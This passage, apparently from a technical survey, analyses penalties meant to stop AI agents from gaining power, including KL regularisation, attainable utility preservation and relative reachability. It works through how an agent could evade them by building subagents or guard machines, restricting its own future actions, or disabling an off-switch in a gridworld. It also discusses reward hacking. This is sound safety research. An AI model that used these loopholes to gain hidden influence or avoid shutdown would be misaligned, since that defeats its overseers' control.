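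Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, are less optimistic about the gap. They imagine a designer who lowers the penalty weight λ a million times with no effect, then on the next step skips the safe range and lands in the dangerous one. Lindner and colleagues add that this can happen with any fixed step size and with other common ways of tuning λ.

There may also be no safe range, for example in environments where small disturbances spread. If people can see that the AI has acted, they may report it, discuss it and change their plans, so even a small useful action could have large and predictable consequences.

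Armstrong and Levinstein suggest two precautions. The task reward should have an upper limit that is fairly easy to approach, so that the agent can't offset a huge penalty with an even bigger reward. The impact measure should also cover millions or billions of varied facts about the world, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and closing prices in Shanghai, because a plan that disturbs none of them is harder to find. The limit on reward wouldn't stop the disguised seizure of control, which has hardly any penalty to offset, but the long list of facts might if the seizure disturbed enough of them. An extremely powerful AI that gained control of the world could set those facts to whatever values it liked, so the penalty has to stop it before then.

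### A penalty with full refunds

A stepwise penalty can penalize a robot even for returning a key. A possible fix is to subtract reward when the robot gains power and add the same amount back when it loses power. However, a theorem on shaping rewards, which designers add to guide learning, implies that the most natural version of this penalty has no effect on the best policy.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, consider an added reward of the form

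F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s is the current state, s′ is the next one, and Φ is any function that assigns a number to each state. They prove that adding F never changes which policies are optimal. To turn it into a power penalty, let P(s) be the measured power in state s and set Φ = −λP. At each step the agent then pays λ(γP(s′) − P(s)), and its discounted payments add up to

λ[(γP(s₁) − P(s₀)) + γ(γP(s₂) − P(s₁)) + γ²(γP(s₃) − P(s₂)) + …] = −λP(s₀)

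Each later state appears twice with opposite signs, so everything cancels except the first term. This requires γ below 1 and a bounded P. The agent can't affect the power it starts with, so every policy receives the same total penalty.

Suppose γ is 0.9 and taking the key raises the robot's measured power from 2 to 3. On the step when it takes the key, the robot receives a penalty of 0.7λ. If it had stayed at a power of 2, it would have received a bonus of 0.2λ, so taking the key loses it 0.9λ on that step. On every later step, it receives a bonus of 0.3λ instead of 0.2λ. Discounted back to the step when it took the key, the extra bonuses add up to exactly 0.9λ, so they cancel the loss even though the robot keeps the key.

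If the designer leaves the discount factor out of the formula and uses the penalty λ(P(s′) − P(s)), the robot receives a penalty of λ for taking the key and no offsetting reward for holding it. This discourages the robot from keeping power, but the penalty for borrowing it is small. A robot that returns the key after n steps receives a total discounted penalty of only λ(1 − γⁿ). With γ = 0.99, the penalty for borrowing the key for ten steps is less than a tenth of the penalty for keeping it forever, and ten steps may be enough to do something irreversible.

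Finite episodes create another gap. After T steps, the formula with γ leaves a penalty of λγᵀP(s_T) for the power the agent holds in the final state. The agent can therefore hold any amount of power mid-episode without extra penalty, provided it gives the power up before the end.

Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner given added rewards of this form makes the same updates as one given no added rewards but different initial Q-values. A power penalty of this form is therefore equivalent to starting with lower Q-values for states in which the agent is powerful. The agent may avoid those states early in training but can stop avoiding them as it learns their value.

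Relative reachability and attainable utility preservation avoid this problem because neither later gives back what it has deducted. Ng and colleagues also prove, conversely, that any other kind of added reward may change the optimal policy unless one assumes more about the environment. (Multiplying the whole reward by a positive number doesn't change it.) They trace some well-known failures of shaping rewards to this. A power penalty must be able to change the optimal policy to restrain the agent, so it can't have their theorem's guarantee that the optimal policy stays the same.

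### Staying close to a reference policy

Another kind of auxiliary term doesn't measure power. It penalises the agent for departing from a reference policy, whose behaviour the designer already knows and finds acceptable. Developers of language models often use such a term. The usual measure of departure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

D(π‖π₀) = Σ π(x) · log(π(x)/π₀(x))

where π₀(x) is the probability of the output x under the reference policy and π(x) is its probability under the new one. If the agent maximises its expected reward R minus β times this divergence, the best policy gives each output a probability proportional to

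π₀(x) · exp(R(x)/β)

For the four plans, this penalty can do what λ could not. Suppose the reference policy waits 50% of the time, does modest work 49% of the time and tries each kind of seizure 0.5% of the time. With β = 4 and only the task reward, the best policy does modest work about 74% of the time and seizes control less than 5% of the time. With β = 1, it seizes control about 67% of the time.

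The penalty protects against seizures only because they were rare under the reference policy. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on training image generators, points out that when two outputs are equally likely under the reference policy, only the proxy reward determines which one is favored. If the disguised seizure had been as common as modest work, the agent would choose it 2.7 times as often as modest work, even with β = 4.

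In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) model the proxy reward as true utility plus an error. The error is heavy-tailed if, under the reference policy, the probability of very large errors falls more slowly than any exponential. They prove that when the error is heavy-tailed, some policies have an arbitrarily high proxy reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy, but no more true utility than the reference policy.

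These policies behave normally almost all the time but very rarely do something with an enormous error. Suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t³. Raising the chance of an error above 1,000 from one in a billion to one in a hundred adds at least 10 to the average proxy reward, at a KL divergence of about 0.15. Producing errors above a million once in 100,000 outputs also adds at least 10, at a divergence of only about 0.0003. If the error were light-tailed, with a chance of e⁻ᵗ of exceeding t, adding 10 through errors above 1,000 would require a divergence of about 10.

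The theorem for policies assumes that the environment adds no randomness and that the reward depends only on the final result, as when a language model writes a text and receives a score for it. It doesn't assume that the error is independent of true utility. The matching positive result does. If error and utility are independent and light-tailed, and utility has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises true utility without limit. (The proof also needs the proxy reward to have a continuous distribution.)

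Kwa and colleagues think that real reward models violate independence. In their example, utility follows a bell curve, and the proxy has large errors only for outputs whose utility lies between −1 and 1. The highest proxy rewards come almost entirely from those outputs, so selecting for the proxy can't push utility above that range. Independence is even harder to defend for a power penalty, because a disguised seizure of power causes both a large error and a large harm.

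It isn't clear how often training would end up this way. Kwa and colleagues note that the policies they construct are only one family of high-scoring policies, and that training with an ordinary KL penalty would more likely increase both reward and divergence. They think the failure is more likely when the designer fixes the amount of divergence. Capping the reward prevents the failure but can distort tasks in which huge gains or losses matter, such as trading shares. The two open reward models they tested looked mostly light-tailed, with one ambiguous result.

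### Comparing where policies go

Laidlaw and colleagues, in *Correlated Proxies* (2024), change both what the penalty compares and how it measures the difference. A penalty on action probabilities can miss a single unusual action that takes the agent somewhere it would otherwise never go. They therefore compare occupancy measures, which record how often each policy takes each action in each state. They also replace KL with the chi-squared divergence,

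χ² = Σ (μ(s, a) − μ₀(s, a))² / μ₀(s, a)

where μ and μ₀ are the occupancy measures of the new policy and the reference policy. They assume that the proxy and the true reward are correlated over the states and actions that the reference policy visits, and they prove that optimising the proxy with this penalty can improve the true reward even though the designer doesn't know what it is.

A short calculation shows why. Rescale both rewards so that under the reference policy each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and let r > 0 be the correlation between them. The true reward then equals r times the proxy plus a remainder that is uncorrelated with the proxy. If the new policy gains g on the proxy, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits how far the remainder can fall, so that

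gain in true reward ≥ r·g − √((1 − r²)(χ² − g²))

With r = 0.6 and a proxy gain of g = 0.9, the true reward rises by at least 0.19 if χ² is 1, but it could fall by 0.33 if χ² is 2.

This is compatible with the result on heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues note that KL remains weak even when it compares occupancy measures, but chi-squared is much more sensitive to rare extreme behaviour. In the example above, making errors above 1,000 happen once in a hundred outputs gives a χ² of about 100,000. Moving to errors above a million raises it to about 100 million, while the KL divergence shrinks. However, the calculation requires both rewards to have finite variance under the reference policy, which some heavy-tailed rewards don't have.

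The advantage of using χ² to penalise an agent that might seek power is that nobody has to measure power correctly. If the reference policy never seizes control, χ² is infinite for any policy that does, whether openly or through another machine. But it is also infinite for any policy with useful behaviour that the reference policy never shows. The guarantee is only of improvement over the reference policy, and it depends on a correlation with a true reward that the designer can't observe directly.

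*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on this by training the agent to do well even if the true reward is the worst one compatible with the assumed correlation. It proves that this objective is equivalent to one with a regularisation term, which is a penalty like those above. The designer still has to assume how strong the correlation is.

### How much a safe objective has to specify

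Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information about the true reward a proxy must contain before it is safe to maximise. Their agent knows its environment and finds the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. They call the result catastrophic if its true value falls below a threshold V†, which is no higher than the value of the best policy chosen without any knowledge of the environment or the true reward. To avoid catastrophe, the proxy must contain at least

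(1/p) · D(V† ‖ v)

bits of information about the true reward. Here v is a number slightly above the value of optimising an arbitrary objective, and D is the KL divergence between two biased coins that come up heads with probabilities V† and v. The number p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a given outcome, averaged over possible environments, for the outcome where this chance is highest. If V† is 0.5 and v is 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a million, the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits.

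The theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is bad gives no information about the others. A power penalty depends on the opposite assumption, that outcomes in which an agent has taken control tend to be bad for similar reasons. Marklund and colleagues partly address this with a second theorem, in which outcomes come in groups and all outcomes in a group have the same reward. Here, p is the chance of reaching any outcome in the easiest group to reach. If "the world stays much as it was" were one such group and the agent could nearly always achieve it, p would be close to 1 and the bound would fall to a few bits. Marklund and colleagues expect p to stay tiny because they think similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together.

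Both theorems also assume that, given the true reward, the proxy doesn't depend on the environment. Attainable utility doesn't fit this assumption, because the agent calculates it from what it has learned about its environment. The theorems are therefore a warning about short, fixed objectives, but they don't rule out a power penalty based on attainable utility.

Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result that they call Goldilocks' Law. However little information the designer can provide, there is some proxy and some amount of KL-limited optimisation with which the agent does better than the best uninformed policy. The proof assumes that there are finitely many policies and outcomes, and that some of the policies that look equally good without information may turn out better than others. The result doesn't show how to find the right amount of optimisation, so the designer faces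 much the same difficulty as in choosing λ.

A designer could instead test the proxy and correct its mistakes before training the agent on it. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) shows why testing on ordinary behaviour may not be enough. Its simplest example has one good output and K bad ones, and the original model produces a bad output with a small total probability ε. The proxy mistakenly rewards every bad output more than the good one.

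Suppose a policy produces a bad output with probability ε = 0.001 and a good output otherwise. The bad output has a true reward of −1 but a proxy reward of +1, and the good output has a reward of 0 under both. The proxy's mean squared error on this policy's outputs is only 0.004. But if the designer optimises the proxy with a KL penalty of weight 0.1 for departing from this policy, about 96% of the new policy's outputs are bad.

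Expert labels on ordinary outputs fix this very slowly, because few of those outputs are bad. If K is 1,000 and each label corrects the proxy only for that exact output, the theorem implies that, with 95% probability, at least a fifth of the trained model's outputs would still be bad after 1.8 million labels. Dandapanthula and colleagues propose labelling outputs that would become likely under some reward function close to the proxy. In this theoretical model, about 20,000 such labels would correct every bad output with 95% probability.

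A power penalty could have the same blind spot. If an agent rarely builds other machines, the designer has few chances to notice that the penalty ignores them. The proposed sampling method helps only if the true reward lies within a chosen distance of the proxy, an assumption that Dandapanthula and colleagues say "typically cannot be verified". This assumption is especially doubtful when an agent disguises how it seizes control, because its real influence may far exceed its measured power.

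## Loopholes constructed on paper

The theorems imply that an imperfect proxy for influence can nearly always be gamed, but they don't show how. Turner and Stuart Armstrong have worked out examples by hand for attainable utility preservation. Most exploit the fact that attainable utility depends on how well the agent would do if it switched from its task to another goal. An agent that will never switch can arrange for such an attempt to go badly, which keeps its measured power low without affecting its actual plans.

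### A machine that guards the survival reward

*Attainable Utility Preservation: Scaling to Superhuman* (Turner, 2020) starts from the version of the penalty whose only auxiliary reward is the survival reward. For a hypothetical agent that can instantly work out the best policy for any goal, Turner thinks this version correctly penalizes gathering resources, dodging immediate shutdown and taking over the world. If the comparison with doing nothing also extends a week ahead instead of one step, the penalty seems to him to cover every classic catastrophe scenario.

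He then describes a way round it. The agent builds a machine that monitors its behaviour. If the machine detects that the agent has started optimising for survival, it holds the agent to its original survival value. Otherwise the machine does nothing.

Suppose that doing nothing gives the agent a survival value of 5, and that seizing a factory would raise it to 10. Under the original formula, the penalty for the seizure is λ · (10 − 5)/5 = λ. Building the machine first incurs no penalty, because the survival value stays at 5. Seizing the factory then incurs no penalty either, because the machine would cut the survival value back to 5 if the agent ever tried to survive for as long as possible. The agent does not plan to pursue survival for its own sake, so the machine never intervenes, and the agent can use the factory for its task.

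Turner thinks designers should expect this kind of loophole because agents mostly gain power in order to do better at their own goals. A designer who selects hard for plans that do well without raising measured power is therefore searching for cases where the usual link between doing well and measured power fails.

### Measuring power by the task itself

Turner's first repair replaces the separate auxiliary reward with the task reward R, which penalizes the agent for becoming better able to do its own task. He relies on a conjecture from an earlier post in the same series, *Attainable Utility Preservation: Concepts*, that unaligned goals tend to have catastrophic optimal policies because of the incentive to seek power. If so, removing that incentive also removes the incentive to cause a catastrophe. The agent would seek power only to get more R, so penalizing increases in its ability to get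 R should remove the incentive to seek power.

The guard machine fails against this version because holding the agent back whenever it pursued R would also hold it back from its task.

Turner argues that an agent maximising R minus a penalty cannot raise that total while its measured ability to get R stays flat. Subtracting a penalty can only lower the total, so in every state the attainable utility for R is at least as high as the attainable utility for the penalised reward. An agent that is about to earn a lot must therefore have a high attainable utility for R. This improves on the survival reward, but it concerns the level of attainable utility, while the penalty depends on the difference between acting and doing nothing, and the loophole that survives all of Turner's revisions exploits this mismatch.

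Turner makes three more changes. He compares only the values of the states that follow an action, because a Q-value also includes the reward for the current step. Otherwise, an agent that earns 1 for tightening a screw would be penalised for doing its job, even if the screw made no difference to its future prospects. He credits the researcher Evan Hubinger with pointing out that this change is safe only if it is safe for the agent to grab whatever reward it can get in a single step, since that reward is no longer penalised.

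The next change is to how the penalty is scaled. The original formula divides it by the value of doing nothing, which grows as the agent becomes more powerful, so the penalty weakens when it matters most. Turner suspects that an agent could go from 50% to 90% of the best possible score by being more useful to its designers and taking basic security precautions, whereas the smaller rise from 90% to 99% would probably mean taking power away from people.

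An excellent planner's attainable utility may also barely change, because it already includes everything the agent could eventually do. Suppose an agent could take over the world in 100 steps and would then earn a reward of 1 on every step. With γ = 0.999, its attainable utility is about 905 before it starts and 1,000 when it has finished, so the takeover raises its measured power by only about a tenth. Turner similarly thinks a superintelligence in a sealed box has only slightly less attainable utility than it would have outside. He therefore divides the change in attainable utility by the amount the agent would lose by idling for one step, which is also small when the changes are small.

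Finally, he stops penalising decreases in the agent's attainable utility. Cautious policies often cause these decreases by not taking the best route to R, and a designer has no reason to discourage that.

With V and Q computed for the task reward R, the result is

Gain(s, a) = E[V(s′)] − E[V(s″)]

Penalty(s, a) = λ · max(Gain(s, a), 0) / (V(s) − Q(s, no-op))

where s′ is the state after action a and s″ is the state after the no-op. If doing nothing is already the best action, the denominator is zero, and Turner's rule is that the agent then does nothing.

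The robot that delivers a box in three moves, with γ = 0.9, shows how strict this is. Its first move takes it to a state worth 0.9, while idling would leave it in one worth 0.81, a gain of 0.09. Dividing this by the loss from idling for one step, 0.81 − 0.729 = 0.081, gives a penalty of 1.11λ. The second move has the same penalty, and the delivery has none because it ends the episode and leaves no future value. After discounting, the robot earns 0.81 − 2.11λ in total, so delivering the box is worthwhile only if λ is below about 0.38. If the delivery took twenty moves, λ would have to be below about 0.014. The penalty applies to every step of progress before the delivery, including steps that nobody would call gaining power.

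This complicates the one check that Turner reports. In the small off-switch level from *Conservative Agency*, an agent with the original penalty disables the switch and finishes the level whenever λ is at most 1, while an agent with the final formula does so only when λ is at most 0.125. The lower threshold may not show stronger restraint, because the robot can't finish that level without disabling the switch. An agent that leaves the switch alone may simply be avoiding the penalty for walking to the goal. Turner notes that the penalty comes from following the best policy before the goal, and he leaves open whether the formula would encourage mild, useful policies in richer environments.

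The new scaling also makes the penalty for an action depend on what else the agent could do at that moment. If the best available step would raise attainable utility by 1,000, a step that raises it by 100 incurs a penalty of only about a tenth of λ. If no available step would raise it by more than 100, the penalty for the same step would be about λ. An agent could therefore gain a lot of power with little penalty by doing so when it could have gained much more.

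### Two buttons and a second robot

Turner also expected the switch to the task reward to rule out a family of loopholes in which the agent builds a subagent. Armstrong (2020) describes these in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*. His examples use the version of the penalty with a separate auxiliary reward.

A robot lives on a grid. It can move one square at a time, handle objects on the eight squares around it, speak, or do nothing. It can also assemble three nearby pieces into a second robot with the same abilities. The task reward is 1 the first time any robot steps on a blue button in the east. The only auxiliary reward is 1 the first time any robot steps on a red button. The robot's attainable utility for the red button is γᵈ, where d is its distance from the button in turns. The robot starts eight turns away, so with γ = 0.9 this value is 0.43.

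The red button stands for anything a designer wants to keep out of the agent's reach. Armstrong suggests imagining that a robot has a small chance of escaping into the real world if it spends too long near the button.

Under the stepwise inaction baseline, the penalty is zero on any turn when the robot does nothing. Once the subagent is running, the robot can therefore stand still forever and pay nothing, whatever the subagent does. Only the building of the subagent could cost anything, and Armstrong shows how the robot can avoid even that:

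1. The robot assembles the pieces. At any point it could still break off and walk to the red button as quickly as before, so its attainable utility doesn't change. (It has to avoid a few awkward choices, such as building the subagent on top of the button.)
2. It programs the subagent to do nothing for two turns and then to carry out whatever plan the robot prefers.
3. It attaches the subagent's legs and switches it on. The attainable utility still doesn't change, because if the robot now set off for the red button, the subagent would stand idle for two turns and couldn't get in its way.

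The robot doesn't set off. It stands still, and two turns later nothing restrains the subagent.

In other environments, the existence of a subagent might make the auxiliary goal easier or harder to reach. Armstrong's general recipe is to program the subagent so that, if the robot pursues the auxiliary goal, the subagent helps or hinders it just enough to keep the attainable utility at its previous level. Once the robot is clearly doing something else, the subagent can act freely. Adding more auxiliary rewards does not make this much harder, because each Q-value assumes that the robot pursues one particular goal from then on, so the subagent only has to respond to one goal at a time. For instance, it could dismantle itself as soon as the robot began to pursue any of them.

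A reader of Armstrong's post objected that this looks circular, since the robot's best way to reach the red button depends on what the subagent does, and the subagent's behaviour depends on whether the robot is taking the best way. Armstrong answered that in the gridworld the subagent only has to move aside if the robot starts moving, which requires no understanding. Heading for the red button is then always the robot's best way to get the auxiliary reward, so a robot that stands still clearly isn't pursuing that reward.

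Rollouts make the trick harder, but how much harder depends on the behaviour they simulate. Suppose the penalty compares the two states after the robot has followed some fixed policy for several turns from each. The robot can then program the subagent to protect the robot's attainable utility only while the robot follows that policy. The subagent is therefore restricted in the simulation, but not in reality, where the robot stands still instead of following the policy.

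This fails if the simulated policy is to do nothing, because the subagent then cannot tell the simulation from reality. Armstrong missed this flaw in his first version and credits a reader with finding it. He concludes that such a penalty works much like the inaction baseline once the subagent exists.

### A weaker restriction under the inaction baseline

In Armstrong's grid, nothing moves unless the robot acts, so the comparison value under the inaction baseline stays at 0.43. His first version of the penalty counts only gains above that value, so the robot is penalized whenever it is fewer than eight turns from the red button.

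The short corridor to the blue button runs close to the red button. If λ is large, the robot avoids it and takes a winding route that lasts 28 turns, which earns a discounted reward of only 0.9²⁸, or about 0.05. A subagent could go down the short corridor in nine turns. If the robot needs five turns to build it, the subagent reaches the blue button after 14 turns, for a reward of about 0.23. Building the subagent is worthwhile as long as it takes fewer than 19 turns. Armstrong also gives a map on which even the long route comes too close to the red button. On that map, using a subagent brings a lower penalty than any other way of pressing the blue button.

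The penalty doesn't reflect that the subagent is one turn away from the red button, because attainable utility depends on what the robot could achieve, and the robot is still eight turns away. An obvious repair is to count the subagent's attainable utility too, but that requires defining a subagent. Armstrong illustrates the difficulty with a boulder rolling past the red button. Neither the boulder nor the subagent can turn south, since physics determines the path of both, through the boulder's momentum and the subagent's program. It is therefore hard to explain why only the subagent "could" have gone south.

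Any rule that covered subagents might also cover people. One commenter on Armstrong's post considers deleting the comparison with inaction from the penalty formula. The agent would then have a reason to stop any human from becoming too good at the auxiliary goal, because the penalty does not distinguish between humans and subagents.

To use the loophole, the robot has to give up control of the subagent. If it could shout "go south!" and the subagent would obey, the robot would be one turn away from the auxiliary reward. Its attainable utility would jump to 0.9, and it would incur the penalty.

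The subagent's movements are also restricted. Suppose the red button fills the short corridor, so that anyone who goes that way has to step on it. The robot could then collect the auxiliary reward by waiting for the subagent to arrive. The robot's attainable utility would climb from 0.48 to 1 as the subagent approached, and it would be penalized for the increase. A subagent on this map has to take the long way round. It can go right up to the red button but can't step on it.

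Armstrong then changes the auxiliary reward so that a robot gets it only by staying on the red button for an odd number of turns. The subagent can now cross the button by pausing on it for one extra turn, which makes the number even. The original robot still can't cross without a penalty, because its attainable utility is calculated as if it would choose an odd number.

So the restriction weakens from "do not gain the power to change this" to "do not change this". Armstrong points out that he and Levinstein had proposed this weaker kind of restriction, in which the AI must leave a long list of facts unchanged. A long enough list might still restrain the subagent a good deal, but it no longer limits power, and the subagent may acquire any ability whose use would not change the listed facts.

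### Why lost power is harder to hide

Armstrong next reverses the penalty so that it counts only losses. On the new map the robot starts 15 turns from the red button, which gives an attainable utility of about 0.21. The robot is penalized if its attainable utility drops below that. The subagent has no legs, so the robot would have to give up its own.

Suppose the robot hands over its legs and the subagent then ignores the robot's orders. The robot can no longer reach the red button. If the subagent also stays away from the button, the robot's attainable utility falls from 0.21 to zero. If the subagent heads for the button, the robot's attainable utility stays above zero until the button is pressed, then is zero forever because the button gives its reward only once. The robot is penalized in both cases.

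A robot with an obedient subagent avoids the penalty without gaming it, because the robot keeps the ability that the penalty was supposed to protect. The robot could order the subagent to the red button, so its attainable utility is preserved, and it then orders the subagent to the blue button instead.

The difference arises because attainable utility is the most the agent could achieve by any course of action. The agent can't fake a high value, because some course of action would have to achieve it. A low value means only that the agent itself couldn't succeed, and another machine might still do so easily. An agent can therefore hide a gain by moving it out of its own reach, but it can't hide a loss without actually keeping the ability.

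Armstrong's conclusions about whether a subagent neutralises each kind of penalty are as follows:

| What the penalty counts | Stepwise inaction baseline | Inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Changes in listed facts about the world | Yes | No |
| Losses in the agent's own abilities | Yes | No |
| Gains in the agent's own abilities | Yes | Mostly |

Relative reachability penalizes only losses of reachability, and Armstrong thinks subagents undermine its purpose much less than they undermine that of attainable utility preservation. This helps little in designing a power penalty, because the remaining penalty on losses doesn't limit how much power an agent gains.

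Attainable utility preservation normally penalizes both gains and losses in attainable utility. A subagent can avoid both penalties by being obedient but slow. In Armstrong's example, the subagent has the only pair of legs. It stays within eight squares of the red button and would always take eight turns to go there if the robot asked, so the robot's attainable utility never changes. Armstrong compares this to keeping little cash in one's pocket while carrying a bank card.

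It is less certain how far this extends beyond toy examples. With many auxiliary rewards, the subagent has to meet many conditions, and it may also have to replace the resources used to build it. Armstrong doesn't construct a subagent for a realistic set of rewards, but he argues that if he could find solutions in small cases, a far more intelligent agent with far more possible actions could find them in large ones. He adds that the subagent only has to reduce the penalty, not eliminate it. This seems plausible for a very capable agent, but the argument relies on the size of the search space.

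### Self-restriction without a subagent

The loophole doesn't require a subagent. Armstrong argues more generally that the penalty depends on what the agent could do in future, so the agent can evade it by restricting its own future actions. For example, if the robot could make itself unable to turn while it walks, it could go straight down the short corridor past the red button. Its attainable utility would never rise, because it could not turn towards the button.

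He also describes an extreme case in which the original agent sits silently in a box inside its own subagent, which is committed to obeying it in circumstances that will never arise. In effect, the subagent is the same agent with fewer restrictions. Turner's guard machine has the same structure, since it restricts what the agent could achieve if the agent ever tried to maximise its survival.

A restriction of this kind is specification gaming when the agent keeps the ability somewhere the measure doesn't cover, such as in another machine or behind a lock that closes only when the agent pursues the auxiliary goal. But a robot that truly can't turn has lost the ability to press the red button, and if that was the designer's only concern, the penalty has worked.

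An appendix to Turner's 2020 post applies self-restriction to his final formula. Turner credits the idea to a commenter called Ofer, and Armstrong raised it with Turner in private correspondence. The argument works without an auxiliary reward because it relies on the timing of the comparison with inaction.

Suppose the agent needs ten turns to build a powerful subagent that will pursue the task reward R. The agent writes the subagent's program first. If the agent finishes on turn 10, the program makes the subagent restrain the agent for one turn. Both lose that turn, so the subagent starts work on turn 11. If the agent pauses once and finishes on turn 11, the subagent starts work on that same turn. At every turn, continuing to build and doing nothing therefore lead to the same attainable utility for R. The gain in the formula is zero, so building incurs no penalty. Afterwards the agent does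 nothing, which also incurs no penalty.

Turner's rule for a zero denominator can hinder this strategy, because it has the agent do nothing when building and doing nothing tie for best. After one such pause the spare turn is gone, and each further step of building incurs a penalty of about λ. The argument therefore works only if some other plan stays slightly better for R throughout, so that doing nothing is never the best action. Armstrong assumes only that building the subagent is close to optimal, which leaves room for a better plan, but requiring one is an extra condition on the environment. The program must also be hard to change, since an agent that could delete the one-turn wait would have gained something by building on time.

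Turner basically agrees with Armstrong that the fundamental issue is an agent's ability to add arbitrary restrictions to its own future actions, and he wonders whether some design could remove the incentive to do this. He also lists a related problem, that his final formula may encourage an agent to smooth out small changes in its attainable utility and to commit itself to permanent inaction as soon as it can.

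He doubts that the problem is fatal. He writes that critics had several times said a flaw doomed the method, and each time the flaw had turned out to be a fixable design choice. Citing Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance of another success from the number of past ones, he says he would be surprised if this flaw were insurmountable. None of his improvements had fixed it, and he grants that this is evidence it is harder than the others, but he doesn't think the evidence is strong.

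The same history could support the opposite forecast, since every repair so far had left a flaw. Turner's more substantive point is that the task looks simple, because a designer only has to keep the penalised agent's attainable utility for R down to stop it from gaining power. His inequality supports this, but his formula doesn't keep attainable utility down. It penalises only the difference that one action makes compared with one step of inaction, so an agent that makes inaction equally good can let both values rise together.

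### A perfect planner in a rich world

For a trained agent to carry out any of these plans, several other things have to be true.

Turner assumes that the agent knows its exact attainable utility after every action, but in practice agents learn estimates from experience. The guard machine lowers the penalty only if the estimate reflects what the machine would do in a situation that never occurs. An agent that had never seen such a machine might keep estimating a high survival value and incur the penalty anyway. But an agent with poor estimates could just as easily miss a real gain in power, so poor estimates aren't a safeguard.

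The environment must also contain something the agent can build with. Armstrong's robot has arms, spare parts and the ability to write any program into a second robot. Most small test environments offer none of these. Turner writes that his original formula can be gamed "if the environment is sufficiently rich" and the agent is sufficiently smart.

An agent that learns by trial and error would also have difficulty learning to build a subagent, because the benefit comes only after a long sequence of exact steps and a half-built subagent brings no reward. The Lego arm described earlier learned nothing when it was rewarded only for the finished stack, and stacking two bricks by chance is much easier than building and programming a robot. An agent that can plan, or that already knows what subagents are when training begins, wouldn't face the same obstacle.

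### The objection that reward is not a goal

The constructions also assume that the agent tries to maximise its penalised reward. Turner now rejects this assumption, and in a note at the top of his 2020 post he calls it a misconception that can seriously damage people's understanding of how AI works. He now thinks the reward signal acts more like a learning rate for each piece of data. It strengthens whatever computations led to the behaviour, and the trained agent need not seek reward.

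He had already expressed doubts in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP. He said that attainable utility preservation doesn't address inner alignment, the problem of whether a trained system ends up with the goal it was trained on. He also called maximising an objective an unnatural frame for producing the properties people want from a very powerful AI.

Turner makes the full argument in his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. He calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward. An agent trained to fetch pizza, for example, would count if it chose the reward over the pizza. He argues that reinforcement learning won't usually produce such agents. A 2023 note limits the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly and don't plan with a model of the environment.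 The essay therefore doesn't cover the perfect planner in Turner's 2020 post.

If Turner is right, an agent trained with a power penalty would not search for ways to lower it. It would have to come across a loophole during training, and the higher reward would then make the behaviour more common. This would make the agent much less likely to find the elaborate loopholes in this section.

The objection weakens the case for the penalty just as much. Turner's argument that an agent will avoid gaining power if doing so is penalised also assumes that the agent chooses its actions by their penalised reward. If it doesn't, a correct formula guarantees no more about the trained agent than a flawed one does, and the penalty's effect depends on which behaviour it strengthened or weakened during training.

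The objection also doesn't rule out specification gaming. Turner (2025), in *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, distinguishes gaming from reward optimisation, in which an AI seeks the reward signal for its own sake. He considers the cases observed so far almost purely specification gaming, such as a language model writing the expected answers to a test into its code. He says such gaming happens often in leading models. He cites an Anthropic experiment as evidence that models don't pursue the signal itself. The company gradually nudged its model Claude towards editing its own reward function, and by his count Claude did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

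The subagent constructions are hard to place in this scheme. They count as specification gaming because the agent leaves the reward signal alone, but it is hard to imagine an agent programming a subagent to wait exactly one turn unless it was reasoning about the penalty formula. A commenter on the version Turner posted on the forum LessWrong had similar trouble with another borderline case and suspected that the distinction might not be very natural. For a designer, the motive matters mainly because it helps predict how likely the behaviour is, since the robot's real influence grows by the same amount whatever led it to build the subagent.

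Turner has also become less confident that reward optimisation won't appear. He says he hadn't appreciated in 2022 that language models learn about reward from text before reinforcement learning begins. Training could then strengthen a tendency to seek it. The models may also have picked up the stereotype that clever AIs always seek reward. He still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce a reward optimiser spontaneously.

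There appears to be no report of a trained agent building a guard machine, a subagent or a lock on its own future actions to lower a power penalty. Armstrong and his readers knew the full formula and found these loopholes by looking for them. The lack of a reported case is weak evidence about more capable agents, because a fair test would need an environment where the agent can build such things and a learning method good enough to discover that building them increases its total reward.

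## Experiments in small gridworlds

The subagent plans need a robot that can build and program machines. Researchers have also tested much simpler ways of keeping a penalty low, using gridworlds, which are rooms of a few squares like the one with the vase.

### Five levels with one mistake each

*Conservative Agency* uses five such levels. Turner and colleagues gave the agent five actions (a step in any of four directions, or the no-op), at most 20 time steps, and a reward of 1 for finishing its task. In every level but the last, the task is to reach a goal square.

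- Crate: the shortest route pushes a crate into a corner, where it stays stuck.
- Human: a person, in fact a block that paces back and forth, crosses the route, and the agent can bump into them.
- Off-switch: the agent shuts down after two steps unless it first disables a switch by touching it.
- Pallet: a pallet is moving towards a person, and the agent can step in and block it.
- Vase: a conveyor belt is carrying a vase towards the edge. The agent earns its reward by pushing the vase off the belt, and the mistake is to put it back afterwards.

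A score hidden from the agent subtracts 2 for the mistake, so finishing the task with the mistake scores −1, worse than the 0 for doing nothing. In the off-switch level, the agent can't reach the goal without disabling the switch, so the best it can do is leave the switch alone and score 0.

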